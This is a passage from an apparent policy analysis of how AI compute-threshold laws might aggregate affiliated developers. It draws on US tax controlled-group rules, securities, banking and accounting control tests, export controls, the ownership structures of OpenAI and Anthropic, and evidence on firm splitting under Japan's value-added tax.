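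Other witnesses defended the use of separate companies. Robert Thomas, who ran a bottled-gas company, said that dealers with several plants had to incorporate each one separately so that a single disaster could not ruin the whole business. About ten such dealers competed with some 4,000 local outlets. Benjamin Botwinick, speaking for New York taxi owners, suggested a compromise that would let a group keep several exemptions, but only on its first $500,000 of profit, which would have allowed it 20 exemptions.

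The committee sided with the House, concluding in its report that large organizations "which are not in reality 'small businesses'" should not collect the benefit repeatedly, whether or not they had business reasons for their separate companies. It estimated that the change would raise $30 million in the first year and $235 million a year once fully in force. Pozen called the larger figure unrealistic, partly because it did not account for the shops that would close. Both figures were forecasts, so they give only a rough idea of what splitting had cost.

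The House wanted to phase out the extra exemptions over eight years, and the Senate committee preferred five. The law as passed ended the election for tax years beginning after December 31, 1974, according to the notes to the Internal Revenue Code's *Earnings and profits*. Closing the gap took 24 years, although the House had tried to close it after one year.

AI developers could reuse the retailers' argument almost unchanged. An independent startup that trains a model with about 4×10^25 FLOP has no reporting duties, so if B trains a model with 4×10^25 FLOP, it could ask why its ownership should matter. The Senate committee had a good answer for the retailers because the exemption was meant for small businesses, and a shop in a chain of 456 isn't one. That reasoning works equally well for a compute law only if the law targets large developers rather than dangerous models.

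### What section 1563 counts as one group

The Internal Revenue Code defines controlled groups in section 1563. Membership does not depend on anyone's consent.

Section 1563 defines a *parent-subsidiary group* as a parent and the chains of companies below it, linked at each step by ownership of at least 80 percent of the votes or at least 80 percent of the value. A subsidiary therefore stays in the group until its parent falls below 80 percent on both measures. Section 1504, which covers consolidated returns, requires 80 percent of both, so falling short on either one removes the subsidiary.

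A *brother-sister group* is a set of companies controlled by the same five or fewer people, estates or trusts. Together, these owners must hold more than half of the votes or value of each company, but each owner's stake counts only up to the smallest percentage they hold in any of the companies. Suppose Ann owns 70 percent of one company and 30 percent of another, and Ben owns the rest of both. Ann and Ben each count for 30 percent, which adds up to 60 percent, so the companies form a group.

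Partners who trust one another can avoid aggregation because the test counts at most five owners. If ten people own two companies in equal shares, any five of them hold exactly half of each, so the companies are not a group.

A *combined group* combines the other two types. If a parent with subsidiaries is also a sister of another company, all of these companies count as one group. Without this rule, the founder's ownership of D would connect D to P but might not connect D to P's subsidiaries.

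Section 1563 also covers two arrangements that section 1504 would miss. If P were an Irish company that owned four American laboratories outright, the four would still form a group, even though P might not count as a member. If P owned 99 percent of a partnership that owned a laboratory, the law would treat P as owning 99 percent of the partnership's stock in that laboratory. A partnership that trained models itself would still be outside the group, because only corporations can be members.

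One of the two features that would need changing for compute is the test of membership. A company generally belongs to the group for a year if it was a member for at least half of the days before December 31. A developer could therefore finish a four-month training run in April, sell the laboratory that ran it in May, and leave the run out of the group's total for the year.

Section 1561 gives a controlled group one allowance and divides it equally among the members, unless regulations permit another split. It doesn't add up the companies' profits and compare the total with a limit. Applied to a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, this approach would give each company in a group of five a threshold of 2×10^25 FLOP. A company that used 3×10^25 FLOP would then have to report even if the other four used nothing. Comparing the group's total compute with the full threshold avoids this problem.

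### Shares held through other people

An owner could easily avoid an ownership test by placing shares with a friend, a spouse or another company, so Section 1563 attributes some shares to people who do not hold them directly.

| Who holds the shares | Whom the law also treats as owner | Where this applies |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, if another person has an option to buy them | The holder of the option | Parent-subsidiary and sister tests |
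| A partnership | Partners with at least 5%, in proportion to their interest | Parent-subsidiary and sister tests |
| An estate or trust | Beneficiaries with at least a 5% interest in the shares | Parent-subsidiary and sister tests |
| A corporation | Shareholders with at least 5% of its value, in proportion | Sister test |
| A spouse | The other spouse, unless that spouse has no part in the company and meets further conditions | Sister test |
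| A child under 21 | The parent | Sister test |
| An adult child, parent, grandchild or grandparent | A relative who already owns more than half of the same company | Sister test |

The rule on options is much stricter here than for joint returns, so P could not take A out of the group by selling shares to a friendly investor and keeping an option to buy them back.

The family rules have a large gap. If the founder gave all of D to an adult daughter, the law would not attribute her shares to the founder, because the founder would no longer own more than half of D. The rules also don't attribute shares between siblings.

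Section 1563 also disregards some shares entirely, which raises everyone else's percentage. It always leaves out non-voting preferred stock with a limited dividend. If a parent already owns at least half of a subsidiary, by votes or value, the section also leaves out shares in the subsidiary held by:

- a trust for the deferred pay of either company's employees
- an officer of the parent, or a person who owns 5 percent or more of it
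- an employee of the subsidiary, if the parent or subsidiary has substantially restricted the employee's right to sell
- a charity that the companies or their leading people control.

Congress added these exclusions because an owner could drop below 80 percent on paper by placing shares with people who would follow the owner's instructions. For example, in a dispute over the 1970 tax year, an auto-parts business owned 71 to 78 percent of its store companies and had arranged for store employees to buy shares in them. If an employee left, a company run by the same managers could buy the employee's shares. The Tax Court disregarded the employees' shares, so the business met the 80 percent test.

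The exclusions work only against splitting, because shares still count if excluding them would remove a company from a group that they had brought it into. In *Alumax*, by contrast, doubts about an owner's power kept a company out.

### Vogel Fertilizer and the missing shareholder

The 1964 law linked sister companies only if one person owned at least 80 percent of each, so two partners who each owned half of every company could easily avoid it. In 1969 Congress extended the rule to groups of up to five owners. Together they had to own at least 80 percent of each company, and their stakes had to total more than 50 percent when each owner's stake was counted only to the extent it was identical in every company.

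The controlled-group statute did not specify whether each of the five or fewer owners counted toward its 80 percent test had to own shares in every company. Arthur Vogel owned 77.49 percent of Vogel Fertilizer, and an unrelated man, Richard Crain, owned the remaining 22.51 percent. Vogel also held 87.5 percent of the votes in Vogel Popcorn, where Crain owned nothing. A Treasury regulation allowed owners to meet the test "singly or in combination", so officials added Crain's shares to Vogel's and treated the two companies as a group.

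The U.S. Supreme Court struck down that part of the regulation in 1982. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Congress was aiming at companies with common owners, and Crain did not own shares in both. Without Crain's shares, Vogel had less than 80 percent of the fertilizer company. The two companies were therefore not a controlled group, and each was entitled to its own exemption even though Vogel controlled both.

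The government objected that the result would change if Crain bought a single share of the popcorn company. Brennan replied that any mechanical test has a sharp cutoff, and that nobody would buy a share just to create a group that raised their taxes. The majority also saw a benefit in requiring shareholders to own part of both companies, since such a shareholder at least knows that both exist. Two justices dissented because they thought the statute was ambiguous and would have deferred to the Treasury.

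Under the decision, an owner could sell just over a fifth of each company to a different outsider, and the companies would not be a group, however many there were. A founder with ten laboratories, for example, could keep 79 percent of each without the laboratories being treated as a group.

Congress removed the 80 percent part of the test in 2004. The founder's 79 percent of each laboratory is now enough by itself, so the Vogel companies would be a group. But the change applies only to the limits in section 1561. Other tax provisions that borrow the definition still use the old two-part test unless they specify another.

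Section 1561 has since lost most of its importance. In 1978, Congress replaced the surtax exemption with a series of tax brackets, which each group had to share. Since the 2017 tax law, section 1561 has limited only one amount, usually $250,000, used to calculate a penalty tax on profits that companies hold back from shareholders. The best version of the sister test therefore now applies to very little.

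### When companies work together without a common owner

Pension law had a different gap. Companies get tax advantages for pension plans that treat ordinary staff fairly, so the law counts all employees of a controlled group as working for one employer. In 1978 and 1979 the Tax Court ruled for two doctors, Thomas Kiddie and Lloyd Garland, who each practiced through a personal company. Each company owned half of a medical partnership and left the partnership's staff out of its pension plan. The court allowed this because owning half of the partnership did not amount to control.

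Congress responded in 1980 with section 414(m), on "affiliated service groups". The section can treat two service businesses as one employer if they regularly work together and one owns any stake in the other. In 1982 Congress extended it to companies whose main business is managing another company. Congress later authorized the Treasury to write further rules against using separate organizations to avoid employee-benefit requirements, which suggests that legislators no longer wanted to close each gap with a new statute.

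Section 414(m) would rarely fit an AI laboratory as written, because it concerns employee benefits and is aimed at businesses like medical practices and law firms, whose income comes from people's work rather than expensive equipment. Its structure is more useful. A similar rule for compute could join P and C even though P has no votes in C, because P owns part of C and works with it on training. The drafter would have to define working together narrowly. Otherwise, an investor with 1 percent of a laboratory and a joint research project with it might have to count all the laboratory's compute.

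### Lowering the requirement to more than half

Congress has also used the controlled-group definition with a lower percentage. The 1969 reform applied a 50 percent test to two smaller tax benefits, one for first-year depreciation and one for investment in used equipment. Section 52(a), which concerns tax credits for hiring, treats the employees of a group as working for one employer and replaces "at least 80 percent" with "more than 50 percent" in the parent-subsidiary test.

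Other provisions also use section 52. One of them determines whether a business is small enough to use simpler accounting methods by adding together the gross receipts of all the related companies and comparing the total with a limit. A developer-level compute threshold needs the same calculation, for compute instead of gross receipts.

However, section 52(a) lowers the percentage only for parents and subsidiaries. For sister companies, it keeps the older test, including the 80 percent requirement from *Vogel Fertilizer*.

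### The example group

Assume that P and its laboratories are US corporations, that many small shareholders own the other 40 percent of P, and that unconnected outsiders own the remaining 21 percent of B.

A is in P's group under every version of the rules. P owns 79 percent of B, so whether B belongs depends on the percentage required for subsidiaries. Whether D belongs depends on the sister test. The founder owns 60 percent of P and all of D, so the identical stake is 60 percent. That passes a test that requires more than half, but it fails the older test because the founder owns less than 80 percent of P and nobody else owns shares in both companies.

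| Version of the rules | Stake needed in a subsidiary | Test for sister companies | Laboratories in P's group | Combined compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1563 from 1969 to 2004 | 80% | 80% in total and more than 50% identical | A | 4×10^25 FLOP |
| Section 1563 since 2004 | 80% | More than 50% identical | A and D | 8×10^25 FLOP |
| Section 52(a) | More than 50% | 80% in total and more than 50% identical | A and B | 8×10^25 FLOP |
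| More than half in both tests | More than 50% | More than 50% identical | A, B and D | 1.2×10^26 FLOP |

Neither section 1563 nor section 52(a) brings the business above 10^26 FLOP, because each leaves out a laboratory that the other counts. A compute law that copied either section whole would therefore not cover the business, but one that combined the lower percentage from section 52(a) with the sister test from the current section 1563 would.

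The attribution rules could change the second row. Through P, the founder counts as owning 47.4 percent of B (60 percent of P's 79 percent stake), just too little to make B a sister company of P. If one other person owned 5 percent of P, that person would count as owning 3.95 percent of B. Together the two would count as owning 51.35 percent, enough to make B a sister company. On a literal reading of the combined-group rule, B would then join A and D, bringing the total to 1.2×10^26 FLOP.

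Employee shares could have the same effect. If B's staff held 1.25 percent of its stock under restrictions that favored P or B, the rules would exclude those shares, and P's 79 percent would become exactly 80 percent of the remaining 98.75. A technology company that pays its staff partly in restricted shares could easily reach 1.25 percent without noticing. P could prevent both results with careful planning, but it would have to track the holdings of B's employees as well as those of its own investors.

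C stays outside the group in every row. P's shares are worth 49 percent of C and carry no votes. Even if five people owned all of P, attribution would give them no more than that 49 percent. An option could bring C in, since the law would treat P as already owning the shares it could buy. Under the lower percentage, an option on shares worth slightly more than 1 percent of C would be enough. But P doesn't need an option, because its contract already lets it decide what C trains.

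## Tests of control, applied to the ownership of AI companies

Company C stays outside every group under the tax rules because P directs its training by contract and holds no votes. Securities regulators, bank supervisors and accountants have dealt with arrangements like this for decades, and their definitions of control can include means other than owning shares. Their tests cover more companies than a test based on share percentage, but they are harder to apply in advance, so it matters who decides whether one company controls another and when.

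### The power to direct management and policies

Rule 405 under the US Securities Act of 1933 defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, directly or indirectly, whether through voting shares, a contract or any other means. The California and New York AI laws describe affiliates in almost the same words as the rule but don't define control, so a court might well use the rule's definition.

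Under Rule 405, a company controls another if it has the power to direct the other's management and policies, even if it never uses that power. A parent that can replace a laboratory's managers therefore controls the laboratory, however independently those managers work.

The company and its lawyers usually decide first who its affiliates are. The question often comes up when a large shareholder wants to sell, because affiliates face limits on how many shares they can sell without registering the sale. Lawyers treat a board seat or a 10 percent stake as a warning sign and then examine the other facts. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally won't rule in advance on whether a particular person is an affiliate, so the first binding answer may come from a court years later.

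That delay is a bigger problem for a compute law than for securities law. A shareholder in doubt can sell fewer shares or register the sale, but a developer needs an answer before training begins.

### Bank law: 25 percent or a controlling influence

The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 restricts the other businesses of any company that controls a bank. Many investors would therefore prefer not to count as controllers, which is the same incentive that a compute threshold gives developers. Under the Act, a company controls another if any one of these is true:

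- It owns or can vote at least 25 percent of any class of the other company's voting shares.
- It controls the election of a majority of the directors, by whatever means.
- The Federal Reserve Board finds, after notice and a chance for a hearing, that it exercises a controlling influence over management or policies.

An investor can check for itself its shares and its power to elect directors. Whether it has a controlling influence is harder to predict, and for many years investors had to infer the Board's views from policy statements and unpublished staff advice. In 2020 the Board published a set of presumptions that combine voting shares with other ties. One of them, on business dealings, becomes stricter as the investor's share of the votes increases.

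| Share of a class of votes | Business with the investor that triggers a presumption of control |
|---|---|
| 5% to just under 10% | 10% of the company's yearly revenue or expenses |
| 10% to just under 15% | 5% |
| 15% to just under 25% | 2% |

The Board also presumes control, regardless of the investor's voting share, if an investor holds a third or more of a company's total equity, has a contract that lets it direct the company's core business decisions, or includes the company in its consolidated accounts. An investor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

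This is a workable compromise between certainty and coverage. Most investors can tell from the schedule how the control test applies to them, and the Board can still act against arrangements the schedule doesn't cover. But the compromise depends on a regulator with expert staff and the authority to issue rulings. Neither California's Department of Technology nor its Attorney General has that role under SB 53.

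Under the Act, only a *company* can have control, so the founder's personal ownership of P and D would not link them. Banking law deals with individual owners mainly through a separate statute on changes in bank control.

### Whose accounts include the company

Accountants need a test of control because a parent must include the companies it controls in its consolidated financial statements. Most countries outside the United States use International Financial Reporting Standard 10 (IFRS 10). Under this standard, an investor controls a company if it has power over the activities that most affect the company's returns, is exposed to changes in those returns, and can use its power to affect them.

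An investor can have power without a majority of votes. In the standard's example, an investor holds 48 percent of the votes in a company, and thousands of other shareholders hold the rest, none with more than 1 percent. If those shareholders have no arrangement to act together, the 48 percent is enough for control. Rights that only protect an investor, such as a veto over a sale of the whole business, do not give power.

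American accounting rules begin with majority voting but have a separate model for a *variable interest entity*, a company whose voting shares do not show who controls it. A company qualifies if, for example, its shareholders lack the power to direct its most important activities. It then belongs in the accounts of its *primary beneficiary*, the party that directs those activities and could also gain or lose significantly from the company.

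The American model followed the failure of a bright-line rule. Accountants had often let a sponsor keep a special-purpose company out of its accounts if outsiders supplied at least 3 percent of the capital at risk. Enron, the energy trader that went bankrupt in 2001, used such companies to keep debt off its books, and had to restate its accounts partly because one of them did not meet the 3 percent minimum. The US accounting standards board replaced the 3 percent rule in 2003 with the test of who bears the risks and receives the rewards, and added the emphasis on power in 2009.

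A company's managers apply these tests first, and its auditors check the result. A compute regulator could rely on much of this work by requiring a parent to count the training compute of every company in its consolidated accounts. Auditors have no stake in the compute threshold, and a parent that left out a laboratory to avoid reporting would also have to misstate its accounts.

However, accounts come out after the period they cover, and many private companies don't publish them. Investment funds generally report the companies they own as investments at fair value instead of consolidating them, so a private equity fund that owned four laboratories outright might consolidate none of them. The accounting tests also require a financial interest, so they would miss an owner that directs a laboratory but takes no share of its profits.

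### The 50 percent line in US export controls

US export controls show what happens when a test of ownership relies on a simple percentage. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps lists of foreign companies that exporters may not supply without a license. Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule Lifting Restrictions Restricted Party Affiliates* explains that these restrictions historically did not extend to a subsidiary just because a listed company owned it. An unlisted subsidiary could therefore buy goods that its parent could not buy without a license.

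BIS changed this on September 29, 2025 with the Affiliates Rule. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025), the rule took effect immediately and extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) notes that the rule also adds together the stakes of different listed owners. If two listed companies each own 25 percent of a chip buyer, the buyer is covered. BIS modeled the rule on a long-standing Treasury rule for economic sanctions.

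The calculation is simple once an exporter has the ownership figures, but getting them is difficult. Fenwick says the rule was a challenge for businesses that lacked ready access to information about who owned their customers. This would be less of a problem under a compute law that made the parent company report, since a parent usually knows what it owns. A cloud company trying to work out which of its customers are affiliated would face the same difficulty as exporters.

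The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks. BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025, in exchange for China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues it through January 10, 2027. The rule remains suspended in December 2026, and its restrictions will return after January 10 unless BIS acts again. Because the suspension was part of a trade deal, it is not evidence that the 50 percent line failed.

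### Headquarters and the ultimate parent

The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips does not use a 50 percent trigger. Before the rule, BIS had held for years that renting out computing power was not an export, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

The test in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers any customer "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" Macau or a listed country. This wording specifies no percentage of shares. The bureau also expects data centers, chip foundries and exporters to investigate their customers, including whether persons in those places directly or indirectly own *or control* them.

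The phrase "ultimate parent" works well for a subsidiary with a single large owner. It is less clear for a joint venture that a Chinese company and a Gulf investment fund own equally, or for a company whose largest shareholder has 40 percent and chooses the managers. The phrase alone does not settle whether either company has a Chinese parent. A company can also move its headquarters while the same people continue to run it.

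The same wording can also exempt a company. The rule adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes companies whose ultimate parent is in the United States if they meet reporting conditions. Some businesses will therefore want to show that they have a particular parent, and others that they do not.

The rule's provision on linked data centers depends on technical links, not ownership, so it gives little help to a drafter who wants to add up affiliates' compute. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest.

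### The example group

Here the tests of control give very different results from the tax rules. The results in the table are for a case where P's contract lets it decide what C trains and training is C's main business.

| Test | Who applies it first | Laboratories grouped with P | Combined compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control under securities law | The company and its lawyers | A, B, C and D | 1.6×10^26 FLOP |
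| Bank Holding Company Act | Investors, using the Federal Reserve's schedule | A, B and C | 1.2×10^26 FLOP |
| Accounting control | P's managers and auditors | A, B and C | 1.2×10^26 FLOP |
| 50% ownership by P | The exporter | A and B | 8×10^25 FLOP |

Under a test of control in fact, P controls C. The securities definition expressly includes power that comes from a contract. C does little except train models, so P makes C's main decision when it chooses what to train. The outside investors could object that P directs only part of the business, because they elect C's directors, who hire the staff and raise the money. That objection is weak here, though it would be convincing if C also ran an unrelated business, such as hospitals.

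Under the bank schedule, P would have to overcome two presumptions of control, because it holds 49 percent of C's equity, well above the one-third line, and directs C's core business by contract. The accounting tests give the same result because P has power over training and nearly half of the gains and losses.

The founder holds a majority of P and all of D, so the two companies are under common control. This makes D an affiliate of P under securities law even if the companies never work together. The accounting rules would normally leave D out of P's accounts, because P neither directs D nor shares in its profits. The founder, as an individual, does not publish accounts that would combine the two.

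The result of the 50 percent test depends on where the count begins. If P were on an export list, the Affiliates Rule would cover A and B. If the founder were listed instead, the Treasury's method would cover P, because the founder owns 60 percent of it. It would also cover A and B through P, and D directly. The compute of these four companies adds up to 1.2×10^26 FLOP. C is excluded in both cases because the stake in it is only 49 percent.

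### OpenAI: the largest investor does not choose the board

AI companies have separated votes, profits and contracts in several ways, mostly to raise money or protect a mission. No filing or report suggests that any of the companies discussed here arranged its ownership to avoid a compute threshold.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. Microsoft held about 27 percent after the change, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. But the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

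The Foundation therefore controls OpenAI under the securities definition and under the bank test for board elections, although it owned slightly less of the company than Microsoft did. It would fail the tax test for consolidated returns because its share of the company's value is too small. It would meet the ownership requirement of the US controlled-group rules, where votes alone are enough, because it can appoint the whole board.

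Microsoft is a harder case because the result under the bank test depends on the rights attached to its shares, not just the size of its investment. If they count as voting shares, holding 27 percent of the class is automatically control. But if the shares don't count as voting shares, because they do not elect directors, Microsoft's stake is below the one-third line for total equity and does not create a presumption of control.

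The UK's Competition and Markets Authority took more than a year to decide a similar question. In December 2023 it asked for comments on whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control the company in fact. A broad control test can therefore take longer than many training runs, even when both companies are famous and cooperate with the regulator.

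OpenAI also brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. Microsoft therefore depends on OpenAI for revenue, but this is not evidence that Microsoft can decide what OpenAI trains.

### Anthropic: two holders of voting power

Anthropic's arrangement is even more unusual. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, lists five classes of common stock, and the classes that matter most for control have no right to profits.

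| Class | Holder | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company organized by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | None |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
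| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, to balance profit against the company's public purpose. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the trust's power was phased in, beginning with the right to elect a small number of directors. The trust now elects the majority of directors.

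Under the bank tests, both the trust and the founders' company would have control, because the trust controls the election of most directors and the founders' company holds more than 25 percent of the votes on general matters. Securities law also allows more than one person to have control, but who has it here depends on how the different powers work together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that is right, the founders have more power than one would expect from the trust's majority on the board.

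Under the accounting test of control, the company would probably have no parent, because neither the trust's share nor the founders' Class F share gives its holder any profit. A compute law that relied only on consolidated accounts would therefore leave out the two bodies with the most formal power over the company. This doesn't change the count today, since neither body is known to train models, but it would if one of them gained control of a second laboratory.

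The balance of power can also change without a sale. Class F lapses if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, the Class F share follows the split among the Class A votes. Class T has no expiry date. A regulator that identified Anthropic's controller only on the day of its listing could be wrong a few years later.

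If one founder left and started a new laboratory alone, it would not be Anthropic's sister company, because no single founder controls the Class F share. If the seven founders owned the new laboratory through the same company, the two laboratories would have a common controller.

Someone other than the owner can also control a share's votes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, votes the shares of two charities (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Those shares cannot outweigh Class F, but in an ordinary company a few such agreements could give someone a majority of the votes. A test based on votes should therefore cover both who owns the shares and who votes them.

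### Scale AI, Elon Musk's companies and Chinese contract groups

Meta's investment in Scale AI has the same ownership percentages as P's stake in C. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49 percent nonvoting stake in Scale, which prepares data for training AI models. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work and kept a seat on Scale's board.

Meta holds 49 percent of Scale's equity but has announced no contract that lets it direct Scale's work, and Scale's main business is data, not training frontier models. The bank schedule would still presume control, because the stake is more than a third of the equity. Under the securities definition, the stake alone would not establish control, and a regulator would have to find out whether Meta could direct Scale in some other way. If Scale produced synthetic data for a Meta model, a law that includes data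 generation might still count the compute used toward that model, whether or not the companies were affiliates.

Elon Musk's companies show why a test of control has to cover individuals as well as companies. Until the rocket company SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, the two were linked mainly through Musk, who controlled both, much as the founder links P and D. A test limited to parents and subsidiaries would have grouped them only after the purchase, even though Musk controlled both before and after it.

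Musk's control of Tesla, which also trains AI models, is less certain because he runs the company but has never held a majority of its votes since it went public. In 2024 a Delaware court found that he controlled Tesla for the purpose of his 2018 pay award, although he held only 21.9 percent of its shares. The judge relied on his position as chief executive and his close ties to directors, among other facts. The court cancelled the award, but Delaware's highest court later reversed the cancellation because it considered it the wrong remedy.

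Delaware's legislature narrowed the test in a 2025 amendment. A shareholder without a majority of votes or the right to elect most of the board now counts as controlling only if they hold at least a third of the votes and have managerial authority. The change gave companies certainty, but it excludes a 21.9 percent holder like the one the court found to be controlling, however much influence they have. Tesla has moved to Texas, so the amendment matters here only as an example of the effect of a minimum percentage.

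In China, many groups rely on contracts for control because the law restricts foreign ownership of internet and media businesses. In a typical group, a holding company in the Cayman Islands sells shares to foreign investors. Its Chinese subsidiary signs contracts with an operating company whose registered owners are the founder or other Chinese citizens. These owners hand over their votes to the subsidiary, pledge their shares to it and give it an option to buy them. The operating company pays its profits to the subsidiary as service fees.

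Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, has long used this structure. Its holding company has included in its consolidated accounts operating companies whose shares it did not own, because it was their primary beneficiary under American accounting rules. A test that counted only shares would put the holding company's stake in them at zero. The Affiliates Rule would also miss them if only the holding company were on a list, unless BIS treated the contracts as ownership.

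The US controlled-group rules might work better than expected, because the option to buy the whole operating company would link it to the group. But the contracts give less secure control than shares would. Companies with this structure regularly warn investors that Chinese courts might not enforce the contracts, in which case control would end.

### Why investors and cloud suppliers should not automatically count

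The ownership of AI companies is a strong argument against responding to these structures with a very low percentage test, perhaps 10 percent, to catch everyone with a large stake.

Before Anthropic's listing, its documents projected that Amazon would hold 14.7 percent of its capital stock and Google 13.7 percent, generally without votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). These projections predate the final price of the offering. Under a 10 percent ownership test based on value rather than votes, Anthropic would be an affiliate of both companies. Amazon and Google also train their own models, so the law would combine the compute of three competitors.

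Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If every investment created an affiliate, and every affiliate's affiliates also counted, OpenAI and Anthropic would be in one group through a shareholder that controls neither. Requiring a minimum stake, of 10 percent or some other figure, would make such groups rarer but would not fix the underlying problem that nobody in the group directs all of it.

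Such a group would also have trouble reporting its total compute. One member would need to know how much the others had used or planned to use, which is valuable information to a competitor, and sharing it could conflict with antitrust law. An investor without control may have no legal right to the figures, and could face a fine for a training run it had no power to stop. Large companies could bear that risk, but some investors might avoid small laboratories because of it.

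Counting investors' compute would gain little, at least for the largest developers. A company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP is already covered, with or without its investors' compute. Affiliation matters for laboratories below the threshold. For those, counting ordinary investors would bring in many innocent companies, whereas C is part of P's business because of its contract with P.

Investors do have influence. Rijo reported that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Such a condition gives a laboratory a reason to favor products that sell, and a company short of cash might find that pressure hard to resist. But its managers still choose which models to train to reach the target, whereas P's contract leaves C's managers no such choice.

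Google's agreement to buy shares also shows that investors and companies already plan around ownership percentages for their own reasons. If the full purchase would take Google above a limit in the contract, part of the investment can become a note instead of shares, according to EconoTimes. A note is debt and would not count in a simple test of share ownership. But treating all debt as ownership would make banks affiliates of the companies they lend to, so the terms of the debt matter more than its size. A lender that can convert its debt into voting shares or choose the training runs is closer to having control than an ordinary lender that expects repayment.

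A large cloud supplier can seriously harm an AI company by cutting off service, but renting out chips does not let it decide what the company trains on them. For example, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic had a contract for computing from xAI, a direct competitor, worth $1.25 billion a month, which would come to $15 billion a year. The contract was disclosed in a SpaceX filing.

Copying the Federal Reserve's schedule unchanged would blur this distinction. Computing is one of a frontier laboratory's largest costs. Under the schedule, a cloud company that held 5 percent of a laboratory's votes and supplied services worth 10 percent of the laboratory's expenses would be presumed to control it. This would treat a common way of paying for chips as a sign of common control, though the same presumption may be sensible for banks, which supervisors want to keep separate from other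 businesses.

The investors' combined position can still justify a closer look. EconoTimes quotes Anthropic as saying that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." Cloud marketplace sales made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. None of these ties by itself lets an investor direct Anthropic's training, and the three companies compete with one another. If a single company supplied a small laboratory's money and chips, bought all its output and had to approve each training run, the approval right would be the best evidence of control, and a regulator could find it in the contract.

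## Whether firms split, and whether AI developers would

A broad test of control creates work for investors and regulators, which is worthwhile only if developers would otherwise split. Many studies, including the Dutch study of the low tax rate, find businesses clustered just below a legal threshold, but a business can also get there without splitting, by selling less or claiming more deductions. Researchers can observe splitting only if they know which companies share an owner, and few data sets record that.

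### Japanese companies and the value-added tax

Japan introduced a value-added tax of 3 percent in April 1989. A company normally owes the tax it has collected on its sales minus the tax it has paid on its purchases. To help small businesses, the government let companies with yearly sales of up to 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) assume that their taxed purchases were a fixed share of sales, 80 percent in most industries. At that share, a company owed 0.6 percent of its sales. If its purchases were actually 65 percent of sales, it would have owed 1.05 percent under the normal rule, so a company with sales of 500 million yen saved about 2.3 million yen ($15,000) a year. A company with sales of 1 billion yen did not qualify, but if it split into two equal companies, each could claim the benefit.

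In *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, Kazuki Onji (2006) looked for splitting in a yearly survey of Japan's listed companies and their domestic subsidiaries. The sample had about 13,800 companies in 1988 and 15,900 in 1990. Between those years, the share of companies with sales right at the 500 million yen threshold rose by 12.4 percent, while companies somewhat above it, up to about 1 billion yen, became rarer. Almost all of the change at the threshold remained after Onji adjusted for the companies' industry, age, region and size. He found no such shift between 1998 and 2000, when 500 million yen was no longer a threshold.

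A group could produce this pattern without splitting, for example by having a subsidiary turn away sales, so Onji also examined 7,619 subsidiaries that 1,842 parent companies founded between 1985 and 1998. Those that began in the two years after the tax took effect were about 7 percentage points more likely to have sales below the threshold than those that began before companies expected the tax. Onji estimated that the tax accounted for 10.7 to 12.7 percent of the companies these groups founded from July 1988 to March 1991. The journal version, Onji (2009), also attributes the clustering below the threshold to the tax.

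The estimate is still indirect, because Onji infers the groups' motives from the timing and size of their new companies. The trucking group S-Line is a clearer case. In November 1988, as the lower house was passing the tax bill, S-Line founded a subsidiary with the same address, telephone number and representative as one of its delivery companies. The two had combined sales of 529 million yen, so a single company would have been 29 million yen over the threshold. S-Line founded another company in 1990 and merged it into the delivery company in 1994, after the government had reduced the tax benefit.

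Onji found a significant response only among the smaller parent companies, probably because $15,000 a year means little to a large one. Groups often separated their transport work, which can run fairly independently of a factory.

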